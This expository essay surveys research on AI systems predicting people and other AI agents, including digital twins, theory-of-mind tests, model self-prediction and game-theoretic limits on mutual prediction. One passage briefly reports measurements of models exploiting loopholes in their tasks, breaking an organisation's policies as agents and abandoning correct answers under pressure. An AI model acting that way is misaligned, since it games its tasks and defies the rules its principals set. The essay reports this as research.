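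Park and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 some of this information and told it to answer as that person would. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's own on 150 survey questions, with some comparisons.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 60.4% |
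| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and other survey answers, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from demographics worked barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. The interview and people's other survey answers each added about nine points, and they partly complemented each other. The interview was better for predicting facts about people's lives, and the other survey answers were better for most attitudes.

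The researchers had removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but people still answered some survey questions in passing. They directly answered about one question in ten, and for about four in ten they said something from which the model could infer the answer. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on general information about people and which opinions they tend to hold together, so some of its errors on these questions may come from missing data.

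Some of Opus 5.5's errors came from not knowing enough about how people like these answer these questions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that had scored only 69.0%, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It then reached 75.2% with the same information about each person that Opus 5.5 had. That was 2.4 points above Opus 5.5's score, so at least that much of Opus 5.5's shortfall came neither from chance nor from a lack of information about the individual. When the researchers fine-tuned the same open model with only demographics, it reached 62.2%, so the training was of little use without the personal information.

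The fine-tuned model is 4.3 points below the rate at which people repeat their own answers. That rate isn't a strict ceiling, so a better predictor might even exceed it. This is least likely for questions about facts and behaviour, where Opus 5.5 already scored 81% and people repeated themselves 85% of the time. On social and moral attitudes the figures were 69% and 79%. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

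### Choices with money at stake

Park and colleagues also had the participants play five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The trust game counted as two games, one for each role. The first player sends money, which is tripled, and the second decides how much to send back. The other two were a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and the prisoner's dilemma.

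Here the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions. With every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average and those from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21.

The correlation between predicted and actual choices within each game shows whether a model can tell generous people from selfish ones, which the average error doesn't show. With interviews and surveys, this correlation averaged 0.11 over the five games, up from 0.04 with demographics. The correlation between people's own first and second choices was 0.44.

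People's choices in the games vary a lot, but that can't explain most of this shortfall. By the square-root rule for noise ceilings, a perfect predictor could still reach a correlation of about 0.66 if reliability were 0.44.

Part of the error came from the model. When it had no information about the player, Opus 5.5 sent half the money in the trust game. Whatever information Park and colleagues gave it about people, it sent only 51% to 59% on average, while real people sent 68%. Fine-tuning on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly because the fine-tuned model gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Even with the interviews and thousands of real choices to learn from, it found little in what people said about themselves that distinguished generous people from selfish ones. The interviews may not contain much of this information. Park and colleagues suggest that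 people's stated values may not reveal how they act when money or their reputation is at stake.

Selling a car is more like these games than like a survey, because the seller gains or loses money depending on how they reply to an offer. A buyer's AI that had interviewed the seller for two hours might know the seller's politics but still predict poorly how they would respond to an offer of $8,500.

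An AI might also misjudge how much its own approach mattered. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments in which people saw one of two or more versions of a situation, such as harm done on purpose or by accident. The simulated people usually reacted in the same direction as the real ones but far too strongly. The difference between versions was typically 4.9 times too large when the simulations used interviews and surveys, and 8.2 times when they used demographics. This was partly because the simulated people within each group were too alike. An AI that tested a friendly and a firm opening on a simulated seller could therefore expect the choice to make a large difference when its effect on the real seller would be slight.

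### The Columbia twins

A group based mostly at Columbia University got a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They built each "digital twin" by giving a language model one real person's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and asking it to answer as that person would. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part in at least one study.

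| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would score higher or lower than others, but the correlation remained low.

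Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given more data predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. For a measure like this in one of the 19 studies, correlation rose from 0.105 when the model had only demographics to 0.555 when it had the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

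The twins' answers were also too similar to each other. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to those of a model given only the person's demographics. On questions with right answers, the twins tended to answer perfectly, which is an error when the person being predicted would not.

### Why the two studies differ

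The headline figures, 72.8% and 0.748, look similar but measure different things. Park and colleagues count a survey answer as right only if it matches exactly. Peng and colleagues give partial credit for being close:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale).

This gives a high score to any predictor that stays near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, a predictor that always says 4 is off by 12/7 points on average. The scale is 6 points long, so the predictor's accuracy is 1 − (12/7)/6, or about 0.71, even though it matches only one answer in seven exactly. A predictor that learns something about individuals has little room to improve on that, so the small gain from 0.746 to 0.748 is partly due to how accuracy is measured.

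The correlations differ even more. Park and colleagues' best-known ones compare a person's answers with the predictions across several questions, one person at a time, while Peng and colleagues make the comparison across people, one question at a time. Nearly everyone tips most in restaurants, less in taxis and least in cafés, for example, so using the same three guesses for everybody would correlate well with each person's tips, but you couldn't use those guesses to tell who tips generously.

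Park and colleagues report both kinds, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters.

| | Across questions, for each person | Across people, for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, predicted from the interview | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits, people's own repeat answers | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Economic games, predicted from the interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Economic games, people's own repeat choices | 0.90 | 0.44 |

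The right-hand column is the one to compare with the Columbia figure of 0.20. Its correlation of 0.56 for personality is still almost three times as high, so the difference in measures explains only part of the gap.

A better language model probably isn't the main explanation for the rest. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, but they didn't get much better results with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini models. Their highest correlation from any version was 0.232. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, and their correlations for the five personality traits still averaged about 0.48.

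How closely the new question relates to the information the model already has about the person seems to matter more. An interview about someone's life and opinions is a good guide to their personality, but a much weaker guide to whether they will share a particular article. The economic games support this explanation. They are famous enough to be in any language model's training data, so they weren't new, but they were far from anything in the interviews, and the correlation of 0.11 was lower than Columbia's.

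Novelty may still affect accuracy on its own. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The Columbia twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known version of the experiment but none in a new version. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. If so, tests that use published experiments make such predictors look more accurate than they would be in a situation nobody has written about.

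Random variation in people's answers explains some of the low correlation in the Columbia study, but probably not much. The study's comparisons with random answers, an uninformed model and demographics don't show how consistently people would answer the same 164 questions if asked again. But if 0.197 were the highest correlation possible, the reliability of people's answers would be only about 0.04, meaning they were almost entirely noise.

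Personal data may also be plentiful but of the wrong kind. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently help, and adding more didn't steadily reduce the error. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead, its answers matched them fairly well, at least for extraversion and neuroticism. The difficulty was therefore in inferring the traits from the posts. The study can't show whether the posts lacked the information or the models missed it, and models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now several generations old.

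### A model trained on human choices

Researchers can train a model on what people did, as with Maia, instead of asking a general language model to imitate them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text.

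Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists usually build for one kind of task at a time. It also did well when the developers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure, or moved to a new domain. These are good tests of whether it learned something general about human choice. But Centaur predicts a participant's next choices from their earlier ones in the same experiment, so these results don't show whether it could predict one person across different parts of life.

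Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to always choose the option labelled J. A person who read this would choose J every time, but Centaur still tended to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions. It could do this by picking up patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, without using the instructions much. Such a predictor can be accurate while the task stays the same but fail when the rules change.

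Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. For example, it can repeat strings of digits far longer than anyone could hold in memory. They conclude that it is a poor theory of how the mind works, however well it predicts choices. Someone who only wants predictions can accept this, since a model can predict people well without working the way they do. But Centaur's recall of the digits is also a failed prediction, because real people would forget them.

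Both criticisms concern the model, so neither shows that the data lack the information needed for better predictions. Training on human choices also doesn't automatically make a better digital twin. Peng and colleagues found that Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for their twins. They suggest several possible reasons, including the weaker Llama model that Centaur was built on and the way they formatted the data.

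### Better models and better data

Park and colleagues ran their predictions with two models about two years apart, which gives some idea of how much a stronger predictor would gain from the same data. With interviews and surveys, accuracy on the survey questions rose from 68.3% with GPT-4o to 72.8% with Opus 5.5. With demographics alone, it rose from 56.2% to 60.4%. The gains are almost equal, so the newer model seems to be better at predicting people in general but hardly any better at using information about a particular person.

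Longer reasoning didn't help either. In a test on 64 participants, Opus 5.5 was right 72.4% of the time at both medium and maximum effort, although it wrote about 12 times as much at maximum. (This test used only the interviews and included some easier questions.) More of the same data also has limited value. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

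These results make it less likely that a much more capable AI would find a great deal more in the same transcripts, but they can't rule it out. A successful prediction shows that the necessary information was in the data or the predictor's general knowledge, but a better predictor might still succeed where another failed. Before Maia, the engines' poor results could have suggested that human chess mistakes were mostly random, but Maia showed that they weren't. Similarly, the Columbia study shows what 2025 language models could infer from 500 answers, and those answers may contain much more information than the models used.

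Different data might help more than a better model, especially for choices like the seller's. In the economic games, a person's first choice had a correlation of 0.44 with their choice two weeks later, while predictions based on a two-hour interview and hundreds of survey answers had a correlation of 0.11. The first choice was the better predictor even if some players simply remembered it and repeated it. A buyer's AI might therefore learn more from how the seller bargained over the last car than from the seller's life story.

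## Whether language models infer other minds or match patterns

These accuracy figures don't show how a model arrives at its predictions. It might work out what a person believes and wants, or continue patterns from its training data, as critics suspect Centaur does. The difference matters most when circumstances change, because past patterns are then a poor guide.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a short story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Someone who considers only where the marble is will say the box.

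ToMnet, a 2018 network that learned to predict simple agents from their past behavior, passed a version of this test. It predicted that an agent would return to where it had last seen an object, even if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that large language models could pass written false-belief tests. The stories used in these tests are common in training data, so a model might have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski therefore had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new ones. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, soon replied that the models failed when the stories were changed slightly. In one of Ullman's versions, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent. The model still answered that a person looking at the bag would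 believe it contained chocolate.

A model can give a wrong answer like this even if it tracks beliefs correctly. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work that traces many such errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Adults sometimes fail altered versions too. But models from the following years could still do very badly on stories that researchers had sought out for their difficulty. GPT-4o got 9% of one such set right, and Llama-3.1-70B got none.

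*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how two open models pass the basic test internally. It reports that one group of components detects when a representation no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The first group does this whether the representation is a character's false belief, an out-of-date photograph or a copied Python variable that keeps its old value after the original changes.

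To check this, they measured how the detectors' activity differed between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model, Qwen2.5-14B, processed stories about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than adding the difference measured on the belief stories did. So the model was using a mechanism that isn't specific to minds, rather than just reproducing a memorised story. A general mechanism for out-of-date information is enough to predict where Sally will look, but it doesn't explain how a model would work out what she wants.

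### Answering, predicting and acting

An AI that can answer questions about beliefs may still be bad at predicting what people do or at choosing a good response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes part of this problem as the gap between literal theory of mind (getting the answers right) and functional theory of mind (adapting to the other agent).

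Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, measured this gap by asking models to create a belief in a character, rather than to say what a character believes, as in the Sally story. For example, a model might have to make Liam think that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model could only move objects and send people in and out of rooms, which controlled what each person saw. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the characters had come to hold these beliefs and had to answer every question about them correctly. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

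| Model | Answered every question | Created the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the worst of these four models at answering questions and by far the best at acting. It was the only model to outperform the 40 people who did the same tasks. Whether it answered a task's questions correctly hardly predicted whether it would succeed at acting. It succeeded at acting on 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and on 73% of those whose questions it had failed. However, the characters in these tasks do whatever the model tells them and have no goals of their own, so the model has to keep track of who saw what but never has to infer a motive.

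A bad prediction can also lead to a good choice. Suppose someone hides in one of two places and picks the left one 60% of the time. A seeker who thinks the figure is 95% is badly wrong but still looks in the better place, while a seeker who thinks it is 49% is much closer to the truth but looks in the worse one. The choice depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 50%.

### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

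In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used this kind of game to test the abilities separately. In every round, a seeker and a hider each choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

The main opponents are programs that learn as they play. The simplest estimates how often the other player chooses each place. More advanced ones assume that the other player is also learning, and try to predict what that player will expect. Since the researchers can read the programs' internal states, they know two numbers exactly in every round:

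- b, the probability that the opponent gives to the model's choosing place 1.
- q, the probability that the opponent itself will choose place 1.

A hider with b = 0.7 expects the model to look in place 1 and will tend to avoid that place, so its q will be below 0.5.

Models could learn to play better without learning to predict well. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves raised its average score as seeker against one of the advanced opponents from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round game. In a separate check on six recorded games, a similarly trained version estimated both b and q less accurately than a constant guess of 0.5 would have.

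Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, on recorded games. Given the opponent's exact rules and its own notes from the previous round, it calculated q to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions. It could therefore do the reasoning when it had this information.

Without the rules, GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the moves. Over 24 games of ten rounds each, its estimates of b were typically off by 0.16, compared with 0.11 for always guessing 0.5. The constant guess is hard to beat because these opponents are seldom very sure of anything. But GPT-5.4's predictions of q were also typically off by 0.24, compared with 0.14 for a predictor that used the same moves and had been trained on other games against the same kinds of opponent. The moves therefore contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, although the trained predictor could also draw on how such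 opponents usually behave.

In the last test, Xie and colleagues supplied the missing beliefs. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96%) when they told it the true value of b, and in 36 (67%) when they gave it its own estimate. It got about 0.3 fewer points per decision with values of b from unrelated games than with the true ones, so the improvement came from having the correct belief and not simply from having a number.

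Acting on a known belief is easy in this game, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. A seeker who knows what the hider expects can just look in the other place. GPT-5.4 failed at the harder step of finding out what the hider expects. The samples are small, though. The 54 decisions come from only six games, and the opponents are all programs in a game with two choices. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

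A model may also work out more than it reports. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical readouts on the activations of three open models playing games with hidden information. In four of five comparisons, the readouts identified hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, more accurately than the models did when asked. But the models used this information poorly. In about 95% of games, they would have done better by choosing the best action for the beliefs in their activations. Telling the models these beliefs in words didn't consistently help them, whereas GPT-5.4 did much better when told the correct beliefs.

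Sometimes a model's belief about its opponent drives its choice. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model through repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. In one round, the model's inclination to betray rose sharply after its reasoning concluded that the opponent always cooperates.

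### Keeping track of who knows what

Two players who can't communicate may still make the same choice if one option stands out to both. Economists call such an option a Schelling point. Finding it can depend on what each player knows about the other, and *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test language models.

Each player has a profession, and both must pick the same word from a list of four. Both also know whether each player knows the other's profession. For a chef and a gardener, the list might be "oven", "spade", "basil" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "basil", which suits both. If the chef knows the gardener's profession but the gardener doesn't know the chef's, the chef should pick "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, the best choice is "time",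 which has nothing to do with either job.

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When just one player knew, most other models picked it only 20–30% of the time, usually because the player who knew didn't account for the other's lack of information. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. When neither player knew, most models scored between 10% and 30% even when instructed to consider what the other knew, and almost always failed without that instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

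The low scores in this last condition are weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers settled on "time" as the expected answer through their own reasoning, and a player who doesn't know how they built the list could reasonably miss it.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on beliefs about beliefs. It first showed that many existing questions are easier than they look. If Amy, Ben and Carol watched together as a cake was moved, the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" can be answered by saying where the cake is now, without three levels of reasoning. In one popular benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-level questions depended on a different event at each level.

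You et al. wrote 1,000 questions without this shortcut. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of the one-level questions correctly, 62% of the two-level ones and 32.5% of the four-level ones. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 69.5% at one level to 16% at four. People in a small pilot study got about 9% of the four- and five-level questions right, though they couldn't reread the stories.

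Most of the difficulty seems to be in combining the levels. GPT-6 Sol got 42% of the four-level questions about written stories right when it reasoned step by step, but 76% when You and colleagues had it list who had seen or heard what and used a short program to look up the answers. An AI that can write and run code could presumably do this for itself. It would also seldom need four levels in a car sale.

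### Predicting other AI systems

If the seller is an AI, the buyer's AI may have advantages it wouldn't have with a person. One is that the seller may be a program short enough to reconstruct. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) hid the code of 75 game-playing programs from 12 language models and asked the models to reconstruct each program by watching it play. The models could also write opponents to provoke revealing moves. In a game where snakes compete for food, for example, GPT-5 worked out that the hidden program avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short.

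The score measures how much closer the rebuilt program's moves came to the target's than a simple starting program's did. The weakest model closed 34% of the gap and GPT-5 closed 72%. Programs that played better were no harder to reconstruct. This method predicts by simulation without access to the original code, but it worked only partially even on programs of a few hundred lines.

Nobody could write out a large language model in this way, but the buyer's AI might still recognise which model it is facing and use what it knows about that model. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the family behind a response, such as GPT or Claude. They were right 33.8% of the time when the target was old enough for its writing to have been in their training data, and 14.9% of the time when it was newer.

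Choi and colleagues also found that models were best at recognising their own family. This may be partly because they tend to answer with their own family's name. On maths problems, GPT models scored 0.37 on F1, which penalises both missed texts and false claims. Two of the nine models in the study were GPT models, so always answering "GPT" would have scored about 0.36 if each model had supplied the same number of texts.

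Recognition has improved much since then. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 35% of those from eight other companies. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. It therefore recognised a company's style, which is little help in predicting how a particular model bargains.

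Looking at other models may be a better way to predict what a model will do than asking the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 language models behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects. The table shows how well different predictions matched the way a model's behaviour varied between situations.

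| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of what it would do | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

In one study, a model's statements about itself mostly described AI assistants in general, with a bias in its own favour. They fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The newest models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

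Other experiments have given mixed results on whether a model has special insight into its own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that models had no consistent advantage over other models in explaining their own behaviour. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of an answer helped others predict its later answers better than explanations from different models that had given the same answer. The results may differ because an explanation of one answer can draw on the reasoning that produced it. A general tendency, such as giving in to pressure 30% of the time, doesn't appear in any single piece of reasoning.

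Shared training probably explains why other models' behaviour is a good guide. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them to be similar kinds of assistant. Some also learn from each other's outputs, which is called distillation. Desai and colleagues found that three leading models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, which fits Anthropic's reports that Kimi's developer had distilled Claude. A model can therefore use itself as a stand-in for another model more safely than for a person. Simulation theory supposes that people predict each other in much the same way.

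How well this works depends on the behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average of other models correlated at 0.89 with a model's tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. The correlation was −0.09 for breaking an organisation's policies while working as an agent, because there the models differed from each other in almost every respect the researchers could measure reliably.

Prediction is easiest when the buyer's AI and the seller's AI are the same model. The buyer's AI could then test an offer of $8,500 repeatedly on a copy of itself. But the copy would lack the seller's private instructions, including the lowest price the seller's AI may accept. The buyer's AI would still have to infer those from the offers, while the seller's AI could run the same test to predict the buyer's AI.

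## Agents that predict each other

When the seller's AI can run the same tests as the buyer's AI, each side's best move depends on what the other predicts. A seller who expects an offer of $8,500 can prepare an answer, and a buyer who foresees that answer may offer something else. It isn't obvious that both predictions can be right. The difficulty is clearest when an agent learns what it is predicted to do and does the opposite.

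### Doing the opposite

Suppose a seller will take a car to auction on either Monday or Tuesday, and cares more about proving the buyer wrong than about the day. If the buyer announces a prediction of Monday, the seller will go on Tuesday. The philosopher Michael Scriven argues in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that keeping the prediction secret isn't always enough to prevent this. A seller who knows everything the buyer knows, and has time to reason it through, can work out the prediction without hearing it and choose the other day, so whatever the buyer predicts will be false.

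Reversing the first prediction doesn't help the buyer, because the seller can copy that step too. Predicting a probability doesn't help either. If the buyer predicts that the seller will choose Monday 30% of the time, the seller can choose it 70% of the time. The seller could also toss a coin, but then the buyer would still be right half the time.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven's argument needs both people to finish their calculations. To predict the seller, the buyer has to copy the seller's reasoning, which includes copying the buyer's. Suppose that copying someone's reasoning takes slightly longer than the reasoning itself. If the seller can think for an hour, the buyer needs a little more than an hour to predict the seller, and the seller would need longer still to copy the buyer, so at least one of them runs out of time. Lewis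 and Richardson see no reason to think that any pair of time limits would be enough for both.

If the seller runs out of time, the buyer's prediction comes true, whereas a buyer who runs out of time can only guess. So for every seller there could be a buyer with enough computing power to predict that seller, and for every buyer there could be a seller with enough to avoid being predicted. But Scriven needs a seller whom no possible buyer could predict. A seller who could put off the choice for as long as necessary would qualify, but if the buyer could wait just as long, neither would ever finish.

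### Forecasts that change the outcome

People who react to a prediction don't always falsify it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast f of the share of voters who will support a candidate. Some supporters stay at home if they expect an easy win, so the actual share is

0.7 − 0.4f.

If the pollster forecasts 70%, the candidate gets 42% of the vote. If the pollster then changes the forecast to 42%, the candidate gets 53.2%. But if the pollster forecasts 50%, the candidate gets 50%. A forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

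Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under quite general conditions, a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls in the same year. The outcome has to stay within some range and must not jump when the forecast changes slightly. A graph of the outcome against the forecast shows why this is enough for a single percentage. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if the outcome changes without jumps in between, its curve must meet the line where forecast and outcome are equal.

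There may be no correct forecast if the outcome jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Suppose a candidate gets 60% support after a pollster publishes any forecast up to 50%, and 40% after any higher forecast. No single forecast is then correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can handle such jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. In this example, the pollster could publish 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. Average support would then be 50%, and anyone checking the forecasts of about 50% would find them accurate on average.

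Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find the correct forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe it. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly, so that support was 0.7 − 0.2f, the correct forecast would be 58.3% instead of 50%. Perdomo's method learns the reactions from experience, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n forecasts, but it needs many comparable forecasts whose results the forecaster can see. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

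A calibrated forecast may also be useless. Suppose shoppers who are told they have a 50% chance of buying a car decide by coin toss, while shoppers who are told any other number always buy. A forecast of 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, but it explains none of the difference between those who buy and those who don't. A forecast of 100% would be right every time. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can be this bad in general, because calibration only compares a forecast with the outcomes it helped to produce.

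Rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee an honest forecast either. The squared-error score encourages forecasters to report the true probability when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But suppose forecasting that a bank will fail frightens its customers, so that a forecast of q makes the probability of failure 0.3 + 0.5q. The honest forecast is 60%, because it makes failure 60% likely, and its expected score is 0.24. A forecast of 100% makes failure only 80% likely, yet its expected score is 0.20, which is better because lower scores mean less error. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome easier to predict.

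### Why rational players may never learn

Voters respond to a pollster's forecast, but in a repeated game both players forecast each other and both respond. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses the game of matching pennies to show how badly mutual prediction can fail. Players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't.

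If the prize is always a dollar, each player should choose heads at random half the time. Neither can foresee the other's choice, but both can correctly predict its probability. Foster and Young replace the dollar with different prizes. A wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, B wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coin shows heads. They play once a day, and the loser buys the prize. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

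For players who care only about today's prize, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose both players are certain to make a particular choice and both predict this correctly. One of them is about to lose and would do better to switch, so a rational player wouldn't make that choice.
2. So if both predictions are roughly right, at least one player must be choosing at random.
3. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. If one is even slightly better, the player always picks it.
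4. For B, they are equally good only if B's prediction about A exactly balances B's tastes. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, for example, then 0.127 × (value of buying a cone) + 0.873 × (value of eating chips) must equal 0.127 × (value of drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (value of buying a shake).
5. B's prediction depends only on B's initial beliefs and the games so far. After any number of days there are only finitely many ways the games could have gone, so there are only finitely many predictions B could be making. If B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that one of these predictions balances them exactly is zero.

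Every day, therefore, at least one player makes a bad prediction, expecting a real chance that the opponent will do one thing when the opponent is certain to do the other.

Players who plan ahead are harder to analyse, because they may take turns or test each other. Foster and Young prove that such players can still fail to learn to predict each other. Their theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their moves at random. (In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.) After small random changes to the payoffs, the probability is one that at least one player never learns to predict the other. That is, the average squared gap between that player's predictions and the opponent's true probabilities doesn't shrink to zero, however long they play.

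The result depends on the demanding assumptions that the players are perfectly rational, that their exact payoffs are private, and that they learn about each other only from observed actions. The last assumption fails if one player is a program whose code the other can read. Step 3 would not apply to noisily rational players, because their probabilities of choosing each option change smoothly as one becomes better than the other. The crossing argument then applies again, so there is a pair of predictions that are both correct, though the players might not find it. Selling a car also differs from matching pennies because both sides can gain from a deal. For games in general, Foster and Young prove only that learning fails with positive probability if the payoffs can vary without limit.

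An outside observer may find the same players fairly predictable. If both use fictitious play, each assuming that the other will choose each move as often as before, the long-run share of heads settles at its equilibrium value, even though the players keep misjudging each other's next move. A shared forecast can also make players more predictable. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster describe a process in which all players respond rationally to the same public prediction from a calibrated algorithm. The players' average behaviour approaches a mixture of equilibria, and the predictions are often close to an equilibrium.

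### A grain of truth

In 1993, before Foster and Young's theorem, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players can learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies for the whole repeated game and updates it by Bayes' rule. If each player's prior gives the opponent's actual strategy any positive probability, their predictions become accurate with probability one, and their play approaches an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition on the priors a "grain of truth".

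Even a very small prior probability of the truth is enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the total prediction error that is proportional to log(1/w), where w is that probability. Lowering w from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the limit.

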